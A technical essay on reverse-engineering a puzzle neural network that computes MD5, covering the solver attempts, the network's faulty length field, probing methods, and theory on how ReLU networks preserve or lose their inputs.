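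Alex could now see the 16 target bytes and needed an input that produced them. His first plan was to give the whole network to a solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a list of conditions. The solver he chose accepts only conditions on weighted sums, and ReLU isn't a weighted sum. The standard remedy is an extra variable n for each neuron, which is 1 if the sum entering ReLU is negative and 0 otherwise. If that sum, z, always lies between −L and U, four conditions force y to equal ReLU(z):

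y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ U(1 − n),  y ≤ z + Ln.

The first and third conditions leave only y = 0 when n is 1, and the second and fourth leave only y = z when n is 0. But the solver may have to try both values of n for a very large number of neurons. Alex let it run, and it didn't finish.

He then looked for neurons he could remove without changing the output, starting with copies and duplicates. A copy can be merged with its original because applying ReLU a second time doesn't change an activation. Jane Street's post says the merge is safe because every value is an integer, but that explains only why there are no rounding errors.

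Another reduction removes neurons whose incoming weights are all positive and whose bias isn't negative. Such a neuron's sum can't fall below zero, so its ReLU does nothing. If the neuron computes y = 2a + 3b and the next layer uses 5y, the next layer can take 10a + 15b directly. After all these reductions, 75,000 nodes remained, which was still too many for the solver.

Alex next worked out the largest and smallest value that each neuron could take, one layer at a time. For example, if a and b each lie between 0 and 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) also lies between 0 and 1. Many neurons had only a few possible values, which let him switch to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. He gave it one variable for each possible value of each neuron, so a neuron with values from 0 to 3 needed four. There were 200,000 variables in total. After a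 day the solver had reduced them to 20,000, and then it stopped making progress.

The remaining problem was to invert MD5, which means finding a message that produces a given 16-byte digest. Zaikin (2024), in *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer*, calls this "still not realistic" for the full 64 steps of MD5. SAT solvers first inverted a 28-step version in 2012, and nobody has inverted a longer one since.

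The number of variables is a poor measure of the problem's difficulty. *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer* (2022), the preprint of Zaikin's paper, encodes 28-step MD5 in only 7,471 variables. At the same rate per step, 64 steps would need about 17,000, close to the 20,000 Alex had left. The encodings differ, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that his reductions had removed nearly everything except MD5 itself and that further reductions would not have made the problem solvable.

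### One step of MD5

Alex didn't yet know that the network computed MD5. He guessed that a puzzle designer who wanted the answer to be hard to find would use a hash function, which is designed to be easy to compute and very hard to reverse. He ran some strings through the network and through several common hash functions, and only MD5's output matched the network's second-to-last layer. The number of target bytes had already ruled out SHA-1, which produces 20 bytes, and SHA-256, which produces 32.

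MD5 pads a short message to 512 bits and divides it into sixteen 32-bit words, X[0] to X[15]. Each word has room for four characters. The four registers A, B, C and D start with fixed values, and 64 steps then update them one at a time. Rivest defines a step as

a = b + ((a + F(b, c, d) + X[k] + T[i]) <<< s).

Here a, b, c and d are the four registers in an order that changes from step to step, X[k] is one word of the message, and T[i] is a constant. The operation <<< s moves the 32 bits s places to the left, and bits that fall off the end return on the right. Addition discards anything beyond 32 bits. At each bit position, the function F picks the bit from c if b is 1 and from d if b is 0.

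Two neurons are enough for one bit of F:

F(b, c, d) = ReLU(b + c − 1) + ReLU(d − b).

F equals c when b is 1 and d when b is 0, because one of its two terms is always 0. MD5 has four rounds of 16 steps, and each round has its own function in place of F. The third round's function is the parity of three bits, so the three-neuron parity network could compute it one bit at a time. Rotation needs no neurons of its own, because the weights can connect each bit to its new position.

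Addition is harder because a carry can travel through every bit position, as it does in 0111 + 0001. For a 32-bit word, an adder that passes the carry along one position per layer would be very deep. Jane Street used a parallel adder, which takes about 20 layers. It determines whether each group of bits produces a carry or passes one on, then combines the groups.

For example, the letters of "dog" have the codes 64, 6f and 67 in hexadecimal, which writes every four bits as one digit from 0 to f. MD5 adds a padding byte, 80, and puts the first character in the lowest byte, so X[0] = 80676f64. In the first step, the registers still have their starting values, so the rest of the inner sum is a constant, d76aa477.

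- Adding the constant to X[0] gives 57d213db, after discarding the overflow.
- Rotating by 7 bits gives e909edab.
- Adding b, which is efcdab89, gives d8d79934.

Register A now contains d8d79934, and none of the three letter codes appears in it.

### One value under several names

Once Alex knew the program, he could use trace matching to search the network for the program's variables. He also found intermediate results, probably including the sum before the rotation. A program that writes each step as a single line never stores that sum in a variable, so the researcher has to split the line to get a trace to search for.

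Interpreting a match is less simple than finding one, because the registers change roles at every step.

| Step | a (overwritten) | b | c | d | Message word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | 0 |
| 2 | D | A | B | C | 1 |
| 3 | C | D | A | B | 2 |
| 4 | B | C | D | A | 3 |
| 5 | A | B | C | D | 4 |

The value that step 1 writes into A acts as b in step 2, c in step 3 and d in step 4. In step 5 it acts as a, and a new value replaces it. Rivest's code keeps the value in A throughout and changes the order in which each step reads the registers. Many other implementations instead move the value from a variable called b to c, and then to d.

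Suppose a researcher uses one of these other implementations and finds 32 neurons that match "c after step 3". The same neurons also match "b after step 2", because the two names refer to the same number on every input. The match therefore identifies the value but not its role. More test inputs can't resolve this, although they could distinguish a text's length from its number of letters, since those differ on some inputs.

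If the network builds F as in the two-neuron version above, a researcher can tell which role the 32 neurons have in the next step by following their outgoing weights. A bit in role b feeds both neurons, with weights of 1 and −1, while a bit in role c feeds only the first and a bit in role d only the second. The researcher could also identify the role by flipping bits. Flipping a bit of b changes the result of F where c and d differ, while flipping a bit of c changes it only where b is 1.

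A single value should also match in many layers, because it survives for four steps and the network has to copy it through every layer in between.

The accounts differ on how the network divides into steps. Jane Street's post reports 32 repeated blocks of 48 layers each. Another solver counted 64 sections of 84 layers, with each section processing four characters. The count of 64 fits MD5 better, since MD5 has 64 steps and each reads one four-character word.

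A division into 64 sections of 84 layers also fits the size of the network, if the 84 includes each ReLU as a separate layer. PyTorch, the software behind the model file, counts layers this way. Each section then has 42 layers with weights, and 64 × 42 is 2,688. The independent write-up counts 2,721 such layers, which would leave 33 for preparing the message and checking the digest. The 32 blocks of 48 layers cover only 1,536, so Alex may have counted only a regular stretch of the network.

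His count still helped him. He asked ChatGPT which hash functions use 32 blocks of computation and learned that nearly all the common ones do, which encouraged him to test them. The other solver noticed the additions, the constants each section loads, and the shift amounts that differ between otherwise identical sections. He described these to ChatGPT, which suggested MD5.

If the network's output matches the MD5 digest for even a single test string, the match can't be a coincidence, because 16 unrelated bytes would agree with the digest with a probability of only 1 in 2¹²⁸. But matches on some strings gave Alex no proof that the network computes MD5 for every input, and in fact it makes an error with the length of texts longer than 32 characters.

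### Where the text survives

After the first step of MD5, register A still determines the first four characters of the message. For example, if A is d8d79934, subtracting efcdab89, rotating the result 7 bits to the right and subtracting d76aa477 gives 80676f64, which contains the letters of "dog". Each of the next three steps adds one word of the message and changes one register, so after step 4 the registers together determine the first 16 characters.

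A linear probe would be poorly suited to recovering the message. Subtraction involves borrowing from one bit to the next, so a message bit can depend on many register bits in a way that no single threshold captures.

At step 5, MD5 overwrites the old value of A with a mixture of that value and the fifth word. The registers have only 128 bits, so from then on they cannot determine every longer text by themselves. The network still needs the message, though, because every round reads all 16 words again. Rivest's specification gives the order for the last round:

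| Steps | Words read, in order |
|---|---|
| 49–52 | 0, 7, 14, 5 |
| 53–56 | 12, 3, 10, 1 |
| 57–60 | 8, 15, 6, 13 |
| 61–64 | 4, 11, 2, 9 |

MD5 last uses word 0 at step 49 and word 9 at step 64. A network that computes the steps in order has to carry each word forward until the last step that uses it.

The step formula turns this into a proof that the text is recoverable. Suppose that trace matching finds all four registers in a layer at the end of step 48, and finds the result of each later step in a later layer. Every later layer depends only on this one, so this layer determines all of those results. Solving the formula for the message word gives

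X[k] = ((new a − b) >>> s) − old a − I(b, c, d) − T[i],

where >>> rotates to the right and I is the function that the last round uses in place of F. The result of step 49 gives word 0, the result of step 50 gives word 7, and so on until step 64 gives word 9. A layer three quarters of the way through the computation therefore determines the whole text, for every input on which the matches hold.

The proof doesn't establish the form in which the layer holds the text. The network probably passes the message along unchanged, since plain copying is by far the easiest way to build such a network. This fits Alex's finding that about 80% of the neurons in roughly 1,500 layers are copying neurons. But not all of those neurons are evidence of copied text, because every step leaves three of the four registers unchanged, and those need copying too. The 80% figure also doesn't show whether the network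 carries a character as one number or as separate bits.

A researcher could settle both points by recording the layers just before step 49 and searching them for traces of each character and each of its bits. Later layers should contain less of the message. After step 56, for instance, the network no longer needs words 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 12 and 14, although it may still copy them forward if the designer didn't remove them.

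An intervention could then distinguish the copies the network still uses from leftovers. Step 64 reads word 9 and updates only register B, which supplies bytes 5 to 8 of the digest. Changing the network's copy of word 9 just before that step should therefore change some of those four bytes and none of the other 12. Changing a leftover copy of word 0 at the same point should not affect the digest.

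### The phrase that no activation contained

The text recovered this way is text that someone has already typed in, whereas the puzzle asked for the unknown text that makes the network output 1. When Alex ran the network on "vegetable dog", the activations depended only on that text and the constants in the weights, so he could only find the text itself, values computed from it, or constants.

The only trace of the answer in the network was the target digest, in the biases of the second-to-last layer. Jane Street intended solvers to find the digest and then guess the phrase. Rivest conjectured that finding a message with a given digest takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, but the puzzle contained hints that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. A list of 10,000 words gives only 100 million such pairs. Alex tried the 10,000 most popular words early on, but at least one of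 the two words wasn't on his list. After several more days of analysis, he found the answer with a longer list. The other solver spent about five days trying to reverse the algorithm before he too turned to guessing, and found that computing MD5 directly was about 1,000 times faster than running the network.

The independent write-up gives the phrase as "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. The write-up needs checking before anyone relies on it, because it prints two different digests for the phrase, and MD5 gives only one digest per message. The thirteenth byte is 75 in the first and 74 in the second. The write-up's decimal list of the same bytes matches the first, so the second is probably a copying error, but it appears in the table meant to verify the answer. The write-up also reports solving the puzzle in about 1.2 seconds, but its word list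 started with the correct phrase, so that time doesn't show how hard the phrase was to find.

This phrase cannot be the only input that passes, although the write-up claims it is. The 95 printable characters can form about 2²⁰³ texts of exactly 31 characters, but MD5 has only 2¹²⁸ possible digests. If MD5 spreads the texts evenly, about 2⁷⁵ of them produce the target digest. Nearly all are gibberish, and nobody knows how to find one. Even with a perfect method of inverting MD5, a solver would therefore have needed the hint about English words to pick out the phrase Jane Street had in mind.

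A network can hide text this well without a hash function. In an experiment from June 2026, researchers trained small feedforward networks to give a high output for 16 secret strings of bits and a low output for everything else. They then tried to recover the secrets by searching for inputs with a high output. One group of networks had balanced training, in which half the examples were secrets and half were random strings. The other group trained on half random strings and half copies of the secrets in which each bit had some chance of being flipped. Most of these copies were near misses, which the network had to learn to reject.

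The table gives the average number of secrets, out of 16, that the best search method recovered. With squared ReLU, each neuron outputs the square of ReLU(z).

| Network | Balanced training | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one layer | 16 | 16 |
| ReLU, two layers | 14.5 | 4.25 |
| ReLU, three layers | 14.5 | 2 |
| Squared ReLU, one layer | 16 | 16 |
| Squared ReLU, two layers | 16 | 4 |
| Squared ReLU, three layers | 14.5 | 0.5 |

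The 0.5 in the last row is barely better than guessing. Each search used about 2% of the computation needed to try every possible string, and random guessing with the same amount of computation would find about 0.3 secrets. The networks had still learned their task, since in the near-miss group every secret scored higher than every wrong string in all the ReLU and squared-ReLU networks.

The likely reason is the same one that made the byte test hard to search. After balanced training, a string that shares most of its bits with a secret can get a fairly high output, so a search can improve its guess one bit at a time. Training on near misses removes this gradual increase, so the output stays low until almost every bit is right.

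The secrets of one-layer networks could still be read from their weights. A single neuron can recognise a string through the signs of its weights. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) is 1 for the input 101 and 0 for the other seven inputs, and its signs +, −, + give the secret if + is read as 1 and − as 0. With more layers, recognising one string can be split across several neurons, so no single row of weights has to contain the whole string.

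The researchers also trained a transformer to read secrets directly from a network's weights, using thousands of networks whose secrets they knew. For three-layer networks with 64-bit secrets and near-miss training, the transformer's 16 best guesses contained 1.82 of the 16 secrets on average. Reading the signs of the first-layer weights, which requires no training, found 1.51.

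## The length field in the MD5 network: a counter and an end marker

The Jane Street network computes wrong digests for long texts, and Alex hoped this error might offer a way to reverse the hash. He spent two days tracing the error to a text-length counter near the start of the network.

### How MD5 pads a message

MD5 works on blocks of 64 bytes, so it has to fill up any message that is shorter. Under the padding rule in Rivest's specification, a text of n characters, with n at most 55, becomes a block with four parts:

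- the n characters, one byte each
- the byte 128, which marks the end of the text
- 55 − n zeros
- the length in bits, 8n, written as eight bytes with the lowest byte first

The specification defines the end marker as a 1 bit followed by zeros. If the message consists of whole bytes, the 1 and the next seven zeros make the byte 10000000, which is 128. The text "dog" becomes the bytes 100, 111, 103 and 128, then 52 zeros, then 24 and seven more zeros.

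"Lowest byte first" matters once the length reaches 256 bits, because one byte holds at most 255. A 48-character text has 384 bits, and 384 = 128 + 1 × 256, so its length field starts 128, 1, 0, 0. These four bytes form word 14 of the message. The field's other four bytes form word 15, which is zero for any text this short.

The marker takes one byte and the length takes eight, which leaves 64 − 1 − 8 = 55 for the text. A 56th character would force MD5 to add a second block and run its 64 steps again, so the network has 55 inputs.

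The network's inputs mark the end of a text with a zero, but MD5 messages can also contain zero bytes. "dog" and "dog" followed by a zero byte are different messages with different digests, yet both give the network the same 55 inputs. The network can therefore compute MD5 only for texts that don't end in a zero byte, which includes all ordinary text.

Both the length and the end marker are easy to compute with ReLU neurons. Let cⱼ be the character code at place j. Then

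pⱼ = ReLU(cⱼ) − ReLU(cⱼ − 1)

is 1 if the place holds a character and 0 if it is empty. The length in bits is 8(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅₅). Byte j of the padded text is cⱼ + 128(pⱼ₋₁ − pⱼ), with p₀ set to 1, because the bracket is 1 only at the first empty place. Jane Street's post says that the first seven layers compute the length but doesn't give the circuit, which may work differently.

### A length that doesn't fit in its byte

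Those seven layers should split the length into four bytes, but they leave all of it in the first byte, even when the length exceeds 255. For 384 bits, the network stores 384, 0, 0, 0.

It then converts the length to binary, with one neuron for each of the places 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. Eight ordinary bits can't represent 384. According to Jane Street, the neurons hold 130, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, lowest place first. The sum is still right:

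130 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 384.

A binary conversion that starts at the highest bit would produce exactly this pattern. Since 384 is at least 128, the top neuron is 1 and 256 remains. Since 256 is at least 64, the next neuron is 1 and 192 remains. The next five neurons are also 1, leaving 160, 144, 136, 132 and then 130, and the lowest neuron gets the final 130. For a real byte the last remainder is always 0 or 1, so the designer had no need to limit it.

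The other rows of this table follow from the same rule. For every length of 256 bits or more, the lowest place holds the length minus 254.

| Characters | Bits | Correct bytes | Network's bytes | Network's binary form, lowest place first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 248 | 248, 0, 0, 0 | 248, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 32 | 256 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 256, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 48 | 384 | 128, 1, 0, 0 | 384, 0, 0, 0 | 130, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
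| 55 | 440 | 184, 1, 0, 0 | 440, 0, 0, 0 | 186, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

For 256 bits, the sum is 2 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 256.

Two more neurons would have prevented the fault. For a whole number L between 0 and 440, q = ReLU(L − 255) − ReLU(L − 256) is 1 if L is at least 256 and 0 otherwise. The first byte should be L − 256q and the second should be q. With L = 384, q is 129 − 128 = 1 and the first byte is 128.

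Jane Street's post says that the digest is wrong for texts longer than 32 characters, and that the stored length is wrong from 256 bits upward, which is exactly 32 characters. Both could be true. At 32 characters the lowest place holds 2, and an adder that begins by summing the digits in each place would handle a 2 just like two ones, writing 0 and carrying 1. The digest could then be correct even though the stored length is malformed. At 33 characters the lowest place holds 10, which is too much for a single carry. Running the network on a 32-character text would show whether the digest is correct at that length.

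### Reading a register whose bits aren't bits

A researcher who expects eight bits may round each neuron's activation to 0 or 1. For a length of 384 bits, this gives eight ones, or 255, as it does for every other length from 32 to 55 characters. A weighted sum of the unrounded activations, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, recovers the right length in all these cases.

A linear probe trained on texts of up to 31 characters makes a different mistake. The lengths of these texts in bits are multiples of 8, so the neurons for places 1, 2 and 4 are always 0. The probe learns the correct weights for the other five neurons, but its weights on these three stay at zero if they start there.

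| True length in bits | Each neuron rounded | Weighted sum | Probe trained on short texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 248 | 248 | 248 | 248 |
| 256 | 255 | 256 | 248 |
| 384 | 255 | 384 | 248 |
| 440 | 255 | 440 | 248 |

The probe has perfect accuracy on new texts of up to 31 characters, so an ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal the fault. On longer texts, it always outputs 31. This looks like a counter that has reached its maximum, although the lowest neuron still distinguishes every length.

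The network therefore stores the length verbatim if the encoding is a weighted sum of the eight places, which holds for all 56 lengths from 0 to 55, but not if it is one bit per neuron, which the rest of the network requires. For example, suppose b = 8 and c = d = 0 in the two-neuron version of F, the function that picks a bit from c or d according to b. It outputs ReLU(8 + 0 − 1) + ReLU(0 − 8) = 7, although choosing between two zeros should give 0. So a linear reader can extract the correct length from a layer while the network computes the wrong digest from the same neurons.

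Rounding still leaves a clue, because 255 isn't a multiple of 8 and so can't be the length in bits of a text made of whole characters. The raw activations are a better clue, because a researcher who checks the largest value of each supposed bit neuron over texts of every length would immediately see 186.

The usual test strings would not have exposed the problem. Rivest's specification includes seven messages with their correct digests, but two are too long for the network and the others have at most 26 characters. The texts used in *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* have at most 17. But if a researcher picks five text lengths uniformly at random from the permitted range of 0 to 55 characters, the chance that all five are 32 or less is only about 7%.

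### Four steps out of 64

According to Jane Street, the malformed length, once in binary form, passes through every layer of the network. But MD5 uses word 14, which contains the length, in only one step of each of its four rounds.

| Round | Step that reads the length | Register updated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | C |
| 2 | 26 | D |
| 3 | 36 | B |
| 4 | 51 | C |

The wrong length does not affect the first 14 steps, so for a text of 40 characters, the registers should match those of ordinary MD5 until step 15 and then diverge. If each step takes 42 layers, as the size of the network suggests, the wrong length passes through nearly 600 layers before it has any effect. A researcher who compares only the registers would find the first mismatch in step 15 and might look for a fault there, although the cause is in the first seven layers.

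After step 15 the mismatch spreads, because each new register value depends on the ones before it. Nearly every later value then differs from ordinary MD5, so the comparison would not reveal a second, unrelated fault in step 40.

The last 13 steps carry the length but don't use it, so changing it after step 51 should not affect the digest, even though a probe could still read it perfectly. The designer evidently didn't remove every value after its last use, so other message words may also survive in late layers.

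### An MD5 program with the same fault

There are so few possible lengths that Alex could test the network's behaviour at every one. Jane Street says these tests and the traces make it possible to write a modified MD5 that departs from the standard at the affected steps and agrees with the network. The post doesn't include the program or give the number of texts it was compared on, so readers can't easily judge how strong this confirmation is.

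The program has to reproduce what the network's adder does with a "bit" of 130 in all four steps. Putting 384 into the length word would change nothing, because ordinary MD5 already has 384 there.

If the modified program matches the network on long texts, that is much stronger evidence than correct digests on short ones. For texts of up to 31 characters, a network with a working length circuit and one with this fault give identical results, so no number of matches can distinguish them. On a 40-character text, the program has to produce a 16-byte digest that differs from ordinary MD5's, and leaving out the correction at just one of the four steps would almost certainly make that digest wrong. A match therefore supports the account of both where the length goes wrong and where the network uses it.

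The match between the program and the network doesn't identify the neurons the network uses. If there were two copies of the malformed length, the program would match whichever one the network used. An experimenter could test specific neurons by correcting the length in the middle of a run. For a 48-character text, this means setting the eight neurons to 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, and the neuron for place 256 to 1, immediately after the conversion to binary. If the diagnosis is complete and those are the neurons that matter, the network should then produce the ordinary MD5 digest. No published account reports this experiment.

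None of this helped Alex find the phrase, because the modified algorithm still looked very hard to reverse even with the fault described exactly. When he sent his findings to the address on the puzzle page, he learned that the fault was an accident. The answer, "bitter lesson", has 13 characters, so its length of 104 bits fits in one byte.

### The end marker

The published accounts describe the length counter in detail, but none shows anyone reading the end marker from the network's activations. The marker's presence is inferred from the network's correct digests for short texts, which would be wrong if the network omitted or misplaced the marker. For "dog", the first message word is 80676f64 in hexadecimal with the marker and 00676f64 without it, so the results differ from the first step onwards. The digests for longer texts are wrong anyway, so for those texts the inference depends on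 the modified program.

This inference is about what the network computes and provides little evidence of how it stores the marker. One neuron might hold the number 128, or a bit neuron might hold a 1. The network might also never form the padded word and instead add the marker's contribution in the step that would read that word. All three designs give the same digest.

The marker would be easy to look for. Ordinary characters have codes below 128, so the marker is the only byte before the length field whose highest bit is 1. In a text of n characters, it is byte n + 1. A researcher could run one text of each length from 0 to 55 and look for 56 neurons that are each active for exactly one text, in order of length.

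Such neurons would also complicate the search for the counter. If mⱼ is the highest bit of byte j, the sum of (j − 1)mⱼ over the first 56 bytes equals n, so a linear probe could compute the length from the end marker alone. A probe with access to the whole layer might therefore score perfectly, even on texts of 55 characters, without using the length field. To test the counter itself, the researcher has to restrict the probe to the counter's neurons.

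## Networks that keep their input by construction, and layers that lose it

The bits, character codes and lengths in the MD5 network are never negative, so a single neuron can copy each of them to the next layer. A value that can be negative needs a different arrangement, because ReLU(−3) and ReLU(−5) are both 0.

The usual solution takes two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and recovers x as their difference:

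x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For x = −3, the two neurons output 0 and 3, and 0 − 3 = −3. The next layer can compute this difference in its own weighted sums, so the copy needs no extra layer. Trace matching would miss the copy because neither neuron equals x on both positive and negative inputs. A linear probe with weights 1 and −1 recovers x exactly.

One neuron can preserve x if x never falls below a known limit −N. The neuron outputs ReLU(x + N), and the next layer subtracts N. With N = 10, the value −3 becomes 7, and the next layer restores it to −3. But −12 and −15 both become 0, and the next layer converts both to −10.

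Smooth activation functions can only copy a value approximately. For example, tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so tanh(0.01x)/0.01 is close to x and turns 2 into 1.9997. After 1,000 such layers, the 2 shrinks to about 1.78, so a very deep network needs a factor smaller than 0.01.

### Registers in a narrow network

Kidger and Lyons (2019) use copies like these in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* to prove that narrow networks, if deep enough, can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. A ReLU network with n inputs and m outputs needs only n + m + 1 neurons per layer.

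The construction starts from an ordinary network with one wide hidden layer and spreads the hidden neurons over successive layers, one per layer. Each layer also has n "in-register" neurons that copy the input and m "out-register" neurons that accumulate the results. The hidden neuron receives the copied input, and the following layer adds its result to an out-register with the right weight.

The three-neuron parity network, whose output is s − 2ReLU(s−1) + 2ReLU(s−2), becomes a network with three hidden layers of five neurons. For the input 111, where s = 3, the values are:

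| Hidden layer | In-registers | Computation neuron | Value in out-register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | ReLU(s) = 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | ReLU(s−1) = 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | ReLU(s−2) = 1 | 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 |

The output is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, which is the correct parity. The out-register must represent −1 during the computation, so its neuron needs an offset of at least N = 1.

The in-registers are 0 in the last hidden layer because no later neuron reads them. The first two layers therefore store the input verbatim, while the third no longer distinguishes 110 from 101.

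Kidger and Lyons also erase the input in one of their proofs. To make the output zero outside a chosen box, they overwrite each in-register with a number that is 1 if that input lies well inside the box and 0 if it lies well outside. They call this "a highly destructive set of operations". For inputs well inside the box, every in-register then holds 1, so from that point on the only information left about the input is in the out-registers.

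In another proof, for neurons that square their input, the in-registers alternate between approximations of x and 1/x. A search for x would find it in only some layers, even though each value can be computed from the other. These are existence proofs with weights chosen by hand, so they don't show that training produces registers.

### A bit string in one neuron

A register can also hold many bits at once. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, pack a string of n bits into the single number

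x = a₁/4 + a₂/4² + … + aₙ/4ⁿ,

where aⱼ is 1 if bit j is 1 and 3 if bit j is 0. Avoiding 0 as a digit leaves it free as a sentinel for a missing digit.

Ordinary binary fractions would be harder to decode. The strings 0111 and 1000 become 7/16 and 8/16, so a network that reads the first bit has to go from 0 to 1 within 1/16. With n bits the gap is 2⁻ⁿ, and with unlimited bits there is none. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, which can't jump. In the base-4 code, x is below 1/2 when the first digit is 1 and at least 3/4 when it is 3, however many digits follow. The first digit is therefore

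lead(x) = 1 + 8ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8ReLU(x − 3/4).

Computing 4x − lead(x) removes that digit and moves the others one place forward. Adding the removed digit back at the end, as lead(x)/4ⁿ, rotates the string without losing anything.

Take the bits 1001. Their digits are 1, 3, 3, 1, so x = 64/256 + 48/256 + 12/256 + 1/256 = 125/256. Four rotations read all four bits:

| Step | Register before | Digit | Bit | Register after |
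|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125/256 | 1 | 1 | 245/256 |
| 2 | 245/256 | 3 | 0 | 215/256 |
| 3 | 215/256 | 3 | 0 | 95/256 |
| 4 | 95/256 | 1 | 1 | 125/256 |

In step 1, for instance, 4 × 125/256 − 1 = 244/256, and adding 1/256 gives 245/256.

Like the neuron that held three bits as a number from 0 to 7, this one stores its string exactly, but a linear probe can read only the first bit perfectly. If all strings are equally likely, the best threshold reads bit k with accuracy 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ, which is 75% for the second bit and 50.02% for the twelfth. Trace matching would also fail if done bit by bit, but would succeed if it compared the neuron's value with the packed number.

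Bournez and colleagues use the packed string as input to a network that checks a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses such as "bit 1 is 1 or bit 2 is 0". Each layer needs only three neurons, one for x, one for a flag p and one for working values. For each clause, a subnetwork divides the flag by 4, adds 3/4, then rotates through all n bits and subtracts the 3/4 if any bit satisfies the clause. The base-4 digits of p therefore record which clauses failed, and the final p is 0 exactly when the string satisfies every clause.

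The paper proves that each of these subnetworks returns x unchanged for every valid code, because n rotations restore the original order. A search would therefore find x at each boundary between clauses, and rotated versions of x between those boundaries.

Another subnetwork in the paper counts the 3s. At each step it adds (lead(x) − 1)/2 to a counter and removes the leading digit without putting it back. For 1001 the counter ends at 2 and the register at 0, so the string can't be recovered from that layer.

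Finding an input that makes such a network output 0 can be hard even when every weight is known. Bournez and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. With three neurons per layer, their proof covers only inputs that are valid codes. To cover all inputs between 0 and 1, they add a fourth neuron that carries a measure of how far the input is from a valid code.

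### How many bits fit

The proof assumes exact fractions, but real networks usually use floating-point numbers. A 32-bit float has 24 binary digits of precision, and each base-4 digit takes two of them, so a float can hold any 12-bit string exactly in this code, enough for one seven-bit character. From 14 bits on, some different strings round to the same number. An ordinary binary fraction would fit 24 bits, so the gaps between codes halve the capacity.

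Errors also grow during decoding, because every shift multiplies them by 4. An error of 0.001 in x becomes 0.256 after four shifts, which is more than the gap of 1/4 between values with different leading digits. A trained network with slightly inexact activations could probably keep only a few bits this way.

Some well-known results about what networks can compute depend on the same unlimited precision. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, prove that a transformer with a fixed number of neurons can simulate any Turing machine. They assume that activations are fractions of arbitrary precision, so a few neurons can hold an unlimited amount of data. With 32-bit floats, a fixed number of neurons can hold only a fixed number of bits.

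### Learning to add exactly

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that, under strong assumptions, training can produce a network that adds binary numbers exactly. The network performs one step of the addition at a time. A loop outside the network rounds its outputs to 0 or 1 and feeds them back in as the next input.

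For each bit position, the input has one block for the two bits to be added and another for the carry. To add 11 and 01, the network first adds the right-hand bits, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. It then moves the carry one position to the left, where 1 + 1 gives another 0 and another carry. The result is 100. Adding two ℓ-bit numbers takes at most 2ℓ passes.

Each training example shows the contents of one block, with all the others empty. Adding ten-bit numbers takes 40 examples, four for each position, although there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible pairs. When the trained network adds two numbers, many blocks are active at once, so the proof has to show that what the network learned about one block doesn't corrupt another.

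For each output bit, the network's average prediction is a weighted sum over the training examples in which that bit is 1. Examples that match the current input have a positive weight, and the others have a negative or zero weight. If the bit should be 1, one example matches. It would take at least four non-matching examples to cancel that example, and there is never more than one, so the prediction is positive exactly when the bit should be 1.

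This result holds for a network with one hidden layer of infinite width and an input encoding that makes the training examples perpendicular to one another. Individual networks vary around the average because of their random starting weights, so the guarantee applies to the averaged output of many separately trained networks. The number of networks required grows roughly with ℓ². The bit length is fixed in advance, and longer numbers require retraining. Back de Luca and colleagues tested networks with 50,000 hidden neurons, but on rearranging bits, not addition.

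The carry is certain to appear between passes because the training data specify which output should hold it. The proof doesn't establish how the hidden layer represents the carry.

### When an ordinary layer loses its input

Most layers have no neurons reserved for copying, but they can still determine their input. For a given input x, let A be the set of active neurons, meaning those with a positive output. Their activations are

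h_A = W_A x + b_A,

where W_A and b_A contain only the weights and biases of the active neurons. If W_A has full column rank, which requires at least as many active neurons as inputs, this equation has exactly one solution:

x = (W_Aᵀ W_A)⁻¹ W_Aᵀ (h_A − b_A).

No other input can give the same activations, because it would have to activate the same neurons and satisfy the same equation. So anyone with the weights can check a recorded activation vector and, if the rank is full, calculate the input without training a probe.

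A layer can pass this test for some inputs and fail it for others. Consider three neurons that compute ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂):

| Input | Activations | What they determine |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, 0 | both numbers |
| (−3, 1) | 0, 1, 2 | both numbers |
| (3, −1) | 3, 0, 0 | x₁ = 3, and x₂ is between −3 and 0 |
| (−1, −2) | 0, 0, 3 | x₁ + x₂ = −3, and neither is positive |

*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari et al., 2020) shows that a ReLU layer without biases is injective on all real inputs if and only if, for every input x, the weight rows w with w·x ≥ 0 span the input space.

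To prove that this is sufficient, suppose that x and y give the same output, and let z be the point halfway between them. Take any row w with w·z ≥ 0. If its neuron is active for both x and y, then w·x = w·y because the outputs are equal. If it is inactive for both, w·x and w·y are at most 0, but their average, w·z, is at least 0, so both are 0. In either case w·(x − y) = 0, and since these rows span the space, x = y.

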